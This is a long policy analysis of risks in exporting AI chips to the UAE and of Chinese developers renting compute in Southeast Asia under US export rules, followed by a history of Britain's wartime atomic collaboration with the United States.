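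On November 19, 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. A Reuters story carried by KFGO valued each allocation at about $1 billion. At Stargate UAE's planned density, 35,000 chips would use about 70 of the site's first 200 megawatts. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department said it was discussing these requirements with the companies and would monitor compliance. The statement does not list the requirements, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they are.

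### Five ways for technology to leak

Someone could take chips out of a data center, or divert them before they arrive, and sell them to China. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. G42's first allocation of 35,000 GB300s has roughly the computing power of 90,000 H100s, so losing all of it would be serious but would not be much larger than the existing trade.

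Inspection is the main defence. The Commerce Department keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and inspectors can compare the machines on site with the delivery records. But a visit shows only what is there that day, and false paperwork can hide a diversion before delivery. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) reports that the chief of the bureau that enforces the rules says it is short of staff.

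Location checks could give some evidence of where a chip is between inspections. A trusted server sends a coded message to the chip and times the reply. Given the speed of light in fibre, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than about 1,000 kilometres away. A server near Abu Dhabi could thus show that a chip was not in China. An unplugged chip sends no reply, however, and the operator may not be able to tell theft from a breakdown until an inspector looks. The July 2026 rule does not require such checks.

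A Chinese customer doesn't need to smuggle a chip that it can use over a network. Mattone (2026) reports in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that Chinese companies already rent chips lawfully in other countries, and that critics of the July 2026 rule fear G42's computing power could be rented to Beijing. G42 told CSIS that it investigates customers thoroughly, especially those that train frontier models. These checks work well against a company that applies under its own name, but less well against a shell company in a third country or a legitimate customer that resells its computing time.

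It matters a great deal who monitors the customers. In a cluster run by Microsoft or OpenAI, an American company approves the accounts and can see when thousands of chips run one job for weeks, a likely sign of training. G42 does this itself on its own machines. A G42 executive complained to CSIS that compliance was raising costs and driving customers to less strict competitors, so the company loses money by being careful. Core42 also encrypts its customers' data so that foreign governments that obtain it cannot read it. Emirati hospitals and ministries want that protection from American courts, but it could also make it harder for American investigators to find out what a suspicious customer was doing.

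Konstantin Pilz, a semiconductor researcher at the Special Competitive Studies Project, told the AI publication Transformer in 2024 that a Gulf state could train a model itself and send it to China. If the UAE did this, customer checks would miss it because the customer on record would be Emirati. No chips would have to leave the data center.

**Copied weights.** Inspectors can't detect a stolen model by counting machines, because copying the weights leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take a little over two hours. If a thief used a hundredth of that speed to avoid attention, it would take about nine days.

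Model weights could leak from Abu Dhabi even if no models are trained there. Inference also needs a complete copy of the model, so OpenAI cannot sell its best model from a local data center without putting the weights there. It can encrypt the weights and limit how much data leaves the building, since text answers are tiny compared with a model. G42 told CSIS that it had adopted more than 100 security controls from a US government standard, and contractors who work for the Pentagon reportedly audit the sites that Microsoft runs. The researchers toured one 21-megawatt site and found its security consistent with normal commercial practice. They doubt that this is enough to stop theft by a state, a weakness that American sites share. Yusuf Mahmood of the research organisation RAND told Transformer that developers should expect weights to be significantly harder to secure abroad. One reason,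 according to Pilz, is that American agencies are less able to investigate and prevent theft there.

**Insiders.** People with authorised access can bypass many of these defences. The usual precautions are background checks, access logs and a rule that two people must approve sensitive actions. An American operator can also reserve the most sensitive jobs for its own staff. These measures work better against a dishonest individual than against a host government, which controls residents' visas and can pressure their relatives. Hiring Americans does not guarantee loyalty to Washington either. Gallagher's letter notes that the State Department had fined American former employees of DarkMatter for breaking arms export law.

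Engineers who learn how to keep thousands of chips working together take that knowledge to their next job. Export rules can restrict the release of controlled technical information to foreign citizens, and contracts can restrict what former employees disclose, but people keep what they have learned, and much useful engineering knowledge isn't controlled. Gallagher worried about research links between Chinese universities and the Abu Dhabi AI university where Xiao held a leadership post. The alleged missile transfer would be another example of leaked know-how. If the Financial Times' sources are right, the most damaging thing to reach China through G42 was software, and the transfer may have been legal.

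### Does an American-run campus solve the problem?

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, argued in June 2025 that fears of smuggling were overblown. He said the newest chips come in racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so an inspector can simply count them. A standard GB300 rack holds 72 chips, so G42's 35,000 would fill fewer than 500 racks, which two people could indeed check in a day. Smuggling is easier with small orders placed through obscure resellers, where nobody expects to check the machines after the sale.

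G42 also has a lot to lose if chips leak. Its business plan depends on American chips, and in late 2024 its executives told CSIS that they hoped to build around five gigawatts of data centers in the UAE. Diverting a few thousand chips would earn it very little compared with that. Al Kaissi, who now runs Core42, goes further, arguing that easier access to American technology will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

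Sceptics worry more about the UAE's loyalty than about missing server racks. "I don't think the UAE is going to be loyal to the US," a former senior American official told Middle East Eye in November 2025. Emirati officials told CSIS that they were willing to drop Chinese AI technology mainly because they thought American technology was better. That reason would weaken if China closed the gap in chips, and by then the UAE would have several gigawatts of American machines and people who knew how to run them.

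Sacks is probably right about the racks, but his argument barely applies to model copying or to customers who disguise their identity. On a site that OpenAI uses, a copied model or disguised access to the chips would be worth more than stolen racks. American operators reduce both risks, so the chips that G42 runs for itself are the weakest part of the arrangement. These chips would be a fifth of the total under the reported draft of the campus deal. Washington could reduce the risk by demanding access to G42's customer records and usage logs, though the unpublished licence conditions may already require this.

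### Private business between Abu Dhabi and the Trump family

Any safeguard also depends on the US government's willingness to punish a breach. Senate Banking Democrats question that willingness because of a deal signed four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. A company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and at least $31 million reportedly went to the family of Steve Witkoff, a World Liberty co-founder who became Trump's Middle East envoy. Xiao and G42's general counsel then joined World Liberty's board, and another G42 executive became its chief strategic adviser while still working at G42.

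The senators list ten decisions since then that benefited the UAE, including the end of the AI Diffusion Rule and the November chip licence. They say the sequence raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme.

World Liberty denied that the investment had anything to do with chip policy and said neither Trump nor Witkoff had taken part in the deal. The White House denied any conflict of interest, and Trump told reporters that his family handled the business.

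The timing does not prove that the money bought the decisions. The Biden administration had already approved some chips for Microsoft's site in the UAE, and Humain received the same allocation as G42 on the same day, which fits a wider policy of selling to the Gulf. But if inspectors found a leak, the administration would have to decide whether to cut off G42, whose chairman had invested in the president's family business.

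## Chinese developers using data centers in Southeast Asia

Chinese AI companies rent computers in Malaysia, Indonesia and other third countries because US export controls have kept the best chips out of China since 2022. For years, American law stopped these companies from importing advanced Nvidia chips but let them use the same chips in someone else's data centers abroad. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closed much of that gap.

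### Why renting was legal

In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, concluded that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to its rules. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian company could therefore buy Nvidia servers and rent access to them to a developer in Beijing, even though shipping those servers to Beijing required a licence.

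Chinese companies had much less freedom to own chips abroad. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with its headquarters in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere. The requirement became less clear in May 2025, when the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Quartz (2026) reports that subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia may then have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. BIS responded in May 2026 with guidance that the requirement still applied. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centers keep using the chips they had, but did not define the term.

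### A training run in Malaysia

The best-documented case comes from *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Huang and Lin (2025). In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training a model. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. Huang and Lin name neither company.

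The engineers carried the data by hand because they thought sending it over the internet could take months. At one gigabit per second, 80 terabytes would take about a week, so they must have expected a much slower connection. Before the trip, their colleagues in China spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, since major changes would be hard once the drives had left.

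In July 2024, the developer had rented from the same data center through a Singaporean subsidiary. Nvidia and its vendors then began checking more strictly who was using their chips, and late that year the data center asked the developer to work through a Malaysian entity instead. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The engineers had packed all the drives in one suitcase in 2024, but on the 2025 trip they divided them among four to avoid attracting the attention of customs officers.

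The engineers took home the data the developer needed, including the model's parameters. It came to several hundred gigabytes, less than 1 percent of the amount they had brought. The servers stayed in Malaysia.

### Renting a cluster from a local owner

ByteDance's arrangement is much larger and more open. Since February 2025 it has leased H100 servers in Malaysia from Aolani Cloud, which Singapore's K3 Ventures and other investors set up in late 2023. Aolani has a holding company in the Cayman Islands and says its customers neither own the chips nor have any claim to them, according to The Decoder.

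In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance and Aolani planned to add about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in 500 racks. Reuters, relaying the story, put the cost at more than $2.5 billion and said that ByteDance wanted the chips for research outside China and for its customers worldwide. Aolani would own and run the cluster. It had only about $100 million of hardware at the time, so the plan would have multiplied its business by 25, and Tom's Hardware notes that it was unclear who was paying. If lenders finance the chips because ByteDance will rent them, ByteDance bears much of an owner's commercial risk without owning the chips. Nvidia had no objection and said that the export rules were designed to allow such clouds.

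In one Indonesian case, two companies stood between Nvidia and the Chinese user of its chips. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker. Inspur, a Chinese company that Washington blacklisted in 2023, owns one-third of Aivres's parent company. Aivres sold 32 racks, containing about 2,300 Blackwell chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million. The chips were in Jakarta, where INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, had the use of them, although PC Gamer's summary of the Wall Street Journal's investigation describes them as having made their way to China. Tom's Hardware reports that lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal.

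The demand attracted investment. Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in all of 2024. A Malaysian investor who put $5 million into a fund that leases AI servers told Huang and Lin that its managers had urged him to "move fast before the rules tighten up".

### The rule of November 2026

According to *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026), the new rule was the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. Its stated purpose is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip export limits.

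The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide. US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller can't escape the requirement simply by not asking.

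BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The threshold is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta would have about seven times the threshold TPP, and ByteDance's planned cluster more than a hundred times.

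The rule adds together data centers that share resources over a network, so a customer can't avoid the threshold by splitting a job between two linked sites. It also covers changes of use, so an owner who bought chips for Malaysian banks could need a licence to turn them over later to a Chinese developer. An exception for commercial recommenders, presumably the systems that choose which videos or products to show people, could matter a good deal to ByteDance.

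A second part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state where many of these sites are located, more easily than a Malaysian company can.

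BIS gave data centers that were already serving large Chinese customers 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS has not abandoned its view that cloud computing is not an export, and the rule mainly regulates the movement of chips, so its leverage over installed chips depends largely on whether their owners want to buy more. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, and companies could challenge them.

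The same rule formally removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, which the US government had never enforced. A Chinese developer that trains a model in Malaysia can still take the weights back to China, much as the four engineers did.

### What the developers expect to lose

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release about every six months. It expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its competitor Z.AI had hoped to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, by the end of 2026. One source said the restrictions could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

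These are forecasts from people close to the companies, and Moonshot's assumes a complete loss of access, although the rule allows BIS to grant licences and does not restrict smaller rentals. Z.AI was already late before the rule took effect, partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Better engineering may make up for some of the loss. Z.AI says that GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model it released in late November, performs like models three or four times its size.

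Even so, doubling the time between releases would be a serious delay in a field that changes every few months. If Moonshot's estimate is right, Washington can refuse a licence and cause the kind of delay that MIRI expects from sabotage, without hacking anything or risking retaliation for an attack.

### How hosts and owners responded

In June 2025, Malaysia's government first said that it was checking the reports about hard drives, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). It responded much faster to the new rule. On November 18, 2026, the day before the rule took effect, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that data centers should comply and that Malaysia would ask Washington to clarify how the licences would work. But he said that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips, that "we cannot simply accuse," and that it wanted names and shipping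 documents before it acted, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

The United States soon blacklisted Megaspeed International, a Singaporean cloud company and Nvidia customer, and six related companies over suspected diversion of chips. Megaspeed had denied the allegations. On November 24, Malaysia said it would tell every data center operator in the country not to host, lease space to or provide services to the seven companies, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). One of the seven, Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix, had reportedly run Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba at a site in Johor.

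Malaysia has strong reasons to cooperate. Data centers and cloud computing accounted for 35.2 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was its largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit, compared with about 38 billion from China. Only 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data center projects were operating in November, so many owners still had to buy their chips.

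Banks had held up about half of all financing deals for new data centers in Malaysia by November 13, before the rule appeared, executives told Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. A property consultant in Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, said that money had not left Johor but that projects with mostly Chinese customers could struggle to raise funds.

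A former project manager in Shanghai told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built. That probably overstates the loss of real business, because he also said operators had reserved far more electricity than they needed to lock in the price, and expected to profit even if they paid penalties for not using it. Owners are now looking for American customers to replace the Chinese ones. The hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 percent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24, which suggests some spare capacity but no collapse.

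### The supplier's power and its limits

Chinese developers moved abroad to get access to chips, but the move didn't protect them from the United States, which controls the supply. The US government has more influence than China or Malaysia over whether a Chinese developer can keep using the machines in Johor, even though it doesn't own them and has no police there. Although China can give orders to ByteDance, it can't license Nvidia chips. Malaysia can enter a data center or cut off its electricity, but it can't replace the chips if Washington stops the next shipment.

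The US controls also have an unusual legal basis, which is the origin of the technology. A rule extends American export controls to some goods made outside the United States with American technology or software. Under this rule, the US government claims authority over a chip in any country, however many times it changes owners. Richardson and colleagues suggest that the government could regulate chips already abroad through the American companies that operate them, but this would not work with Aolani or Indosat, which are not American.

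Enforcement still depends on knowing who the customer is, and the sceptics have a good case on this point. The Kuala Lumpur company with three local directors existed because the data center had asked its customer for a less conspicuous name. Malaysia's advisory covers only companies the US government has already identified, and a developer can register a new one. Singapore has said it has no legal duty to enforce other countries' export controls, though it won't let businesses use their association with Singapore to evade them. If host countries wait for evidence from a US agency short of inspectors, many small tenants will escape notice.

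A large cluster is much harder to hide, because its operator has to borrow $2.5 billion, order 500 racks and tell the lender who will pay the rent. A developer could instead rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites, which would be enough for experiments or for answering users' requests. But training one large model requires fast links between the chips, and linked sites count together towards the threshold. The rule will probably stop most openly financed clusters on the scale of ByteDance's but miss a fair number of rentals on the scale of the suitcase run.

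Washington also needs less help from the host government to punish a data center owner who serves a hidden Chinese customer than to find one. Once it has identified the owner, it can refuse them new chips whether or not Malaysia agrees. That threat would matter less to an owner who planned to earn back the cost of their current machines and then leave the business. It would also weaken if Chinese chips became good enough to replace American ones in these data centers. Some Chinese developers had already switched to domestic chips by 2025, and the November rule gives the others a reason to try.

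## How Britain moved its atomic project to North America, 1940–1958

During the Second World War, Britain moved a large part of its atomic bomb project, code-named Tube Alloys, to Canada and the United States, and in 1943 merged it with the American Manhattan Project. Britain gave up much more than Chinese developers who rent chips in Malaysia, who keep their own projects and take the results home. The move kept the work safe from German bombers, and the two allies had a bomb by 1945. But the United States controlled the factories, and in 1946 it almost completely stopped sharing with Britain.

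### Britain's lead in 1941

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need about a kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form that makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Other physicists had thought in terms of tons of uranium. The new figure was too low, since by December 1942 American scientists expected an efficient bomb to need 25 kilograms. Even so, the article *Crucial Helpful Practically Nil* credits the calculation with making a bomb seem possible and strengthening Britain's position in its talks with the Americans.

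A British committee known as MAUD then studied the idea for a year. According to *The Bomb and the Special Relationship* (Kimball 2007), it reported in July 1941 that a bomb was practical and that Britain could have one by the end of 1943. Churchill approved a program on August 30. The American effort was still small, and the chairman of its uranium committee had locked the MAUD reports away without telling his colleagues everything in them. Mark Oliphant, a Birmingham physicist, discovered this on a visit that August and took the findings to leading American scientists himself.

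On October 11, 1941, President Roosevelt wrote to Churchill to suggest that they correspond or talk about MAUD's subject. Churchill did not agree until December, and British officials turned down American proposals for closer cooperation. They were happy to exchange findings but wanted to keep their own project. In a comment on Wellerstein's *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (2012), the historian Robert Norris wrote that they were condescending about the American program and naively believed their own was better.

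### Why the work had to leave Britain

The two main forms of uranium are chemically identical, so separating them takes a huge factory. MAUD preferred gaseous diffusion, which involves turning uranium into a gas and pumping it through metal barriers full of microscopic holes. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter, so they pass through slightly faster. Each barrier enriches the gas only a little, so a plant needs thousands of them in a row.

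In 1941 the Oxford physicist Franz Simon estimated that a plant producing a kilogram of uranium-235 a day would cost £5 million to build. By 1943 the estimate for the same output in wartime Britain had risen to as much as £50 million. Officials also considered a reactor to make plutonium, another bomb material. They would have had to build it in Canada, which would have taken up to five years and cost £5 million, plus several million more for materials. The whole program would have needed 20,000 workers, half a million tons of steel and half a gigawatt of electricity, about half the planned load of Stargate UAE. Britain could have supplied these resources only by diverting them from the rest of the war effort, and the bomb would probably have come too late to affect the war in Europe.

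German bombing had already disrupted British research, and a diffusion plant would have been an obvious target. In September 1941 a government panel therefore recommended building a pilot plant in Britain and a full-scale plant in Canada, which was out of the bombers' range and in the Commonwealth. The United States had far more money and industry than Canada, but it would expect to control any plant it paid for.

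The American program grew quickly after Pearl Harbor. On July 30, 1942, Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for Tube Alloys, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was a "dwindling asset". "We now have a real contribution to make to a 'merger'," he wrote, adding that Britain would soon have little or none. Churchill thought he already had an understanding with Roosevelt, because the two had agreed in June to share information without restriction. But they had put nothing in writing. Kimball notes that the lack of a written record later allowed the Americans running the project to be ignorant of the policy, or to pretend to be.

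### Heavy water and the Montreal laboratory

The first large group to move came from Cambridge and worked on reactors. Several of them had begun the work in Paris, where Hans von Halban and his colleagues wanted to use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Heavy water slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. A reactor filled with heavy water can therefore run on natural uranium, some of which becomes plutonium.

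In 1940 a Norwegian hydroelectric plant was the only large-scale source of heavy water. A French agent brought its entire stock, about 185 kilograms, to France shortly before Germany invaded Norway. When France fell in June, Halban's group escaped to England, and the steamer *Broompark* carried the heavy water there. The British kept it in Wormwood Scrubs prison and later in the library at Windsor Castle.

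The British government wanted to send the group to the United States, close to American reactor research and raw materials. American officials objected that only one of the group's six senior scientists was British, and they worried about the patents that the French members claimed. As a compromise, the group went to Canada, whose government agreed to split the costs with Britain. Britain's half came out of a billion-dollar war gift from Canada, so Canada in effect paid the full cost.

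The first eight staff reached Montreal at the end of 1942. Their temporary house was so crowded that they used the bathrooms as offices and stored papers in the bathtubs. The laboratory eventually employed more than 300 people, about half of them Canadian.

Britain had moved its scientists to Canada without first securing the uranium and heavy water they needed for a reactor. Canada had uranium mines, and a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, was about to start producing heavy water, but contracts gave the United States control of both supplies.

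### The American cut-off

The US Army took over the American project in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. Scientists had exchanged findings freely until then, but the project was now moving from research to building factories. On December 14, James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior science adviser, wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, arguing against sharing the new work. The next day, Bush's Military Policy Committee repeated much of the letter in a report to the government, *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942, National Security Archive).

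The committee reasoned that allies exchange military secrets only to help win the war they are fighting together. Britain had decided to rely on American factories and had told the Americans that it had no plans to manufacture uranium-235 or plutonium during the war. It therefore could not use American manufacturing information during the war, so the committee saw nothing unfair in withholding it.

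The committee also worked out what the American project would lose in a complete break with Britain. British results on diffusion were useful but not vital, because the Americans had already decided to go ahead without them. Halban had perhaps thought harder about heavy water reactors than anyone in either country, but the project could survive without his group. Canada might hold back the half ton of heavy water a month due from Trail, but American plants were to make at least four times as much by January 1944. The committee was less sure about uranium ore because it did not yet know how much Colorado could supply.

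It recommended giving each side only the information it could use immediately. Britain would still get full details of the American diffusion plant, since British engineers were working on the same process. It would get basic science on plutonium and heavy water but no plant designs, and nothing on the design of the bomb.

The restrictions took effect in January 1943. The Americans would supply Montreal with heavy water only if the laboratory limited its research to the lines suggested by DuPont, the company building the American plutonium reactors. Work in Montreal had stopped by June, and the Canadian government proposed closing the laboratory.

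Churchill complained repeatedly to Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser. In his telegram of February 16, *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)* (1943), he protested that the American War Department was asking for British results "while refusing altogether any information about theirs". He sent two more messages on February 27 and another on March 20, according to the State Department's *List of papers*. Hopkins promised to reply soon, but in mid-April he was still telling the British foreign secretary that a reply would come.

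In May Churchill went to Washington with studies of an independent British project, and Roosevelt reluctantly agreed to resume sharing. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, weakened Britain's case by telling the Americans that Britain wanted the bomb mainly to restrain the Soviet Union after the war, because Bush's policy was to share only what would help win the current war. But the Americans also had reasons to compromise. Conant had raised the question of sharing again in March, and the Military Policy Committee had decided that British scientists would benefit some parts of the project, including bomb design.

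### The Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill signed a secret five-clause agreement in Quebec on August 19, 1943. According to its preamble, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste wartime resources, so a "far greater expense" had fallen on the United States.

**No use against each other.** Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other.

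Britain and the United States each agreed not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. This was the most valuable thing Britain obtained. On paper, it gave Britain a veto over a weapon that the United States was building largely with its own money and on its own soil.

Neither Britain nor the United States would pass information to a third party without the other's consent. Britain therefore needed American permission to tell the French about research that French scientists had helped start.

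**Commercial rights.** The president would decide the terms on which Britain could share in any postwar industrial or commercial benefits. Churchill disclaimed any interest beyond what the president considered "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world". American officials had suspected that Britain wanted to build a nuclear industry at their expense, partly because the head of Tube Alloys came from the chemical company ICI. The disclaimer addressed this suspicion but left Britain's future industry dependent on the goodwill of whoever was president.

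**Joint management and information.** A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree on the program, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about the agreement. Its members and their immediate technical advisers would share all information. Other scientists would share information fully with those working in "the same sections of the field". Information on the design, construction and operation of large plants would be shared under special arrangements, which the committee would approve where they helped to finish the bomb sooner.

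The wording on plants preserved much of the December 1942 policy. Britain was not building a plutonium plant, so it could not easily show that learning how to build one would speed up the bomb. According to Norris, Groves used the phrase about "ad hoc arrangements" to control what the British learned.

In a note to Cherwell in May 1944, which Kimball quotes, Churchill admitted that people might later judge the agreement "too confiding". But he was sure that Britain could get nothing better, and he did not fear that the Americans would "maltreat us or cheat us".

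### What British scientists saw

Soon after the agreement, Groves gave the British a copy of his latest progress report to Roosevelt, and the size of the American program staggered them. James Chadwick, the physicist who had discovered the neutron, led the British mission and sent as many scientists as Groves would accept. He included some young ones so that they could take their experience back to Britain.

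British scientists saw the most of the project at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Frisch and Peierls worked there, and Wellerstein thinks the British mission made a major contribution to making the bomb work. William Penney, an expert on shock waves, calculated the effects of the explosion, served on the committee that chose the target cities and watched the bombing of Nagasaki from an observation plane.

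The British mission saw almost nothing of Hanford, the site in Washington state where reactors made the plutonium, though Chadwick visited once. They learned a good deal about plutonium at Los Alamos, but not how to run the factories that produced it.

The Montreal laboratory revived in April 1944, when the Combined Policy Committee approved a heavy water reactor in Canada. Groves lent the laboratory 19 short tons of heavy water, about 90 times the stock that had left France. Its scientists could use data from American research reactors, but not from Hanford. The Americans would not tell them how to separate plutonium, but supplied irradiated uranium from which the Montreal chemists could work out a method themselves. The British physicist John Cockcroft replaced Halban as director, and all the French scientists had left by January 1946, one of them because Groves insisted.

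Britain never tested its veto over the bomb's use, so nobody can know whether the United States would have held back if Britain had refused. According to Kimball, Churchill casually initialled a note telling officials to go along with whatever the Americans decided. He had kept most of his government out of the matter. In March 1944 he refused to let Anderson inform the ministers in charge of the armed forces, and the Cabinet apparently never discussed the bomb's use, according to the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*.

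Conant's fear of leaks proved justified. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British mission at Los Alamos, passed information to the Soviet Union. Wellerstein judges him the most significant of the wartime atomic spies. But the leaks had begun before the merger. Soviet intelligence knew of the MAUD work by September 1941, and Fuchs was already spying when he worked on Tube Alloys in Britain. The move to Los Alamos gave him access to much more valuable secrets.

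### How Britain lost its rights

In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in a memorandum at Hyde Park that full collaboration on atomic energy, both military and commercial, should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Roosevelt died seven months later, and American officials could not find their copy of the memorandum. Someone had filed it among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently thinking that "tube alloys", the British code name for the atomic project, had to do with naval guns. The British sent a photocopy in July 1945, but Groves questioned whether it was genuine.

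In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a new statement supporting "full and effective cooperation". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by R. Gordon Arneson, records the argument that followed. Clement Attlee, the new British prime minister, wanted American help to build plutonium reactors. He argued that Britain had voluntarily given up its atomic work at home during the war and was entitled to information in return. Truman answered that the statement covered only basic science and he would not have understood it as a promise to help build plants.

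American officials also doubted that they should help put plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain. The project had moved to North America partly because of German bombers, and fear of another war now made the officials reluctant to let it return. They would have accepted a plant in Canada, but the British did not want to depend on Canada for their plutonium.

Congress then ended British access to American atomic research with the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, known as the McMahon Act. The British had recently arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union while at the Montreal laboratory, and this gave the act's supporters a new reason for secrecy. Most of Congress also knew nothing of Britain's claims, because Roosevelt and Churchill had kept the Quebec Agreement secret. Kimball notes that Congress did not learn of it until 1947.

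In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had resented the way his American counterpart talked to him, and said, "We've got to have this thing over here whatever it costs."

Britain still had some leverage because it held uranium that the United States needed. The two countries had agreed in July 1946 to divide new ore equally, and stocks built up in Britain while the American program ran short. According to Arneson, Washington entered new talks in late 1947 wanting the British stockpile, a larger share of ore from the Belgian Congo, British help in buying uranium from South Africa, and an end to the untidy wartime agreements. An understanding of January 7, 1948 replaced the Quebec Agreement. Britain lost its veto over the American bomb, and most of the ore went to the United States. In exchange, the Americans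 shared information in nine agreed areas, though less than the British wanted. The understanding also ended the American president's say over British commercial uses of atomic energy.

The new arrangement did not forbid a British bomb. When Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, became alarmed that Britain was working towards one, Bush replied in *British Plutonium Production* that the British had not broken the agreement the two sides had made that January.

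The people who came home from North America helped Britain build its own bomb. In *Canada's Plutonium Contribution to Britain's Nuclear Weapons Programme*, the official historian Gowing (1974) traces a Canadian connection through Cockcroft and an American one through Penney. Cockcroft took charge of Britain's new atomic research centre at Harwell. The British also used plutonium separation methods that scientists had developed in Canada. Penney ran the design work and began by writing down how the American plutonium bomb worked and which questions he still had to answer.

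Britain tested its atomic bomb on October 3, 1952, in the Monte Bello Islands off Australia, but the test did not restore cooperation with the United States. A month later the United States exploded a far more powerful thermonuclear device, and Britain was again years behind. Britain tested its own two-stage thermonuclear weapon in November 1957, shortly after the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, shocked Washington. Congress amended the McMahon Act, and in July 1958 the two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, under which they still exchange nuclear materials and information. Britain's success and the alarm over Sputnik both contributed to the change, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

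### How timing changed the terms

Working alone, Britain would almost certainly not have had a bomb before the end of the war. Even in peacetime, and with the help of Los Alamos veterans, Britain took five years and nine months to get from the ministers' decision to the first test. So the merger produced a bomb sooner than Britain would have alone, but Britain owned none of the bombs and could not make one until 1952.

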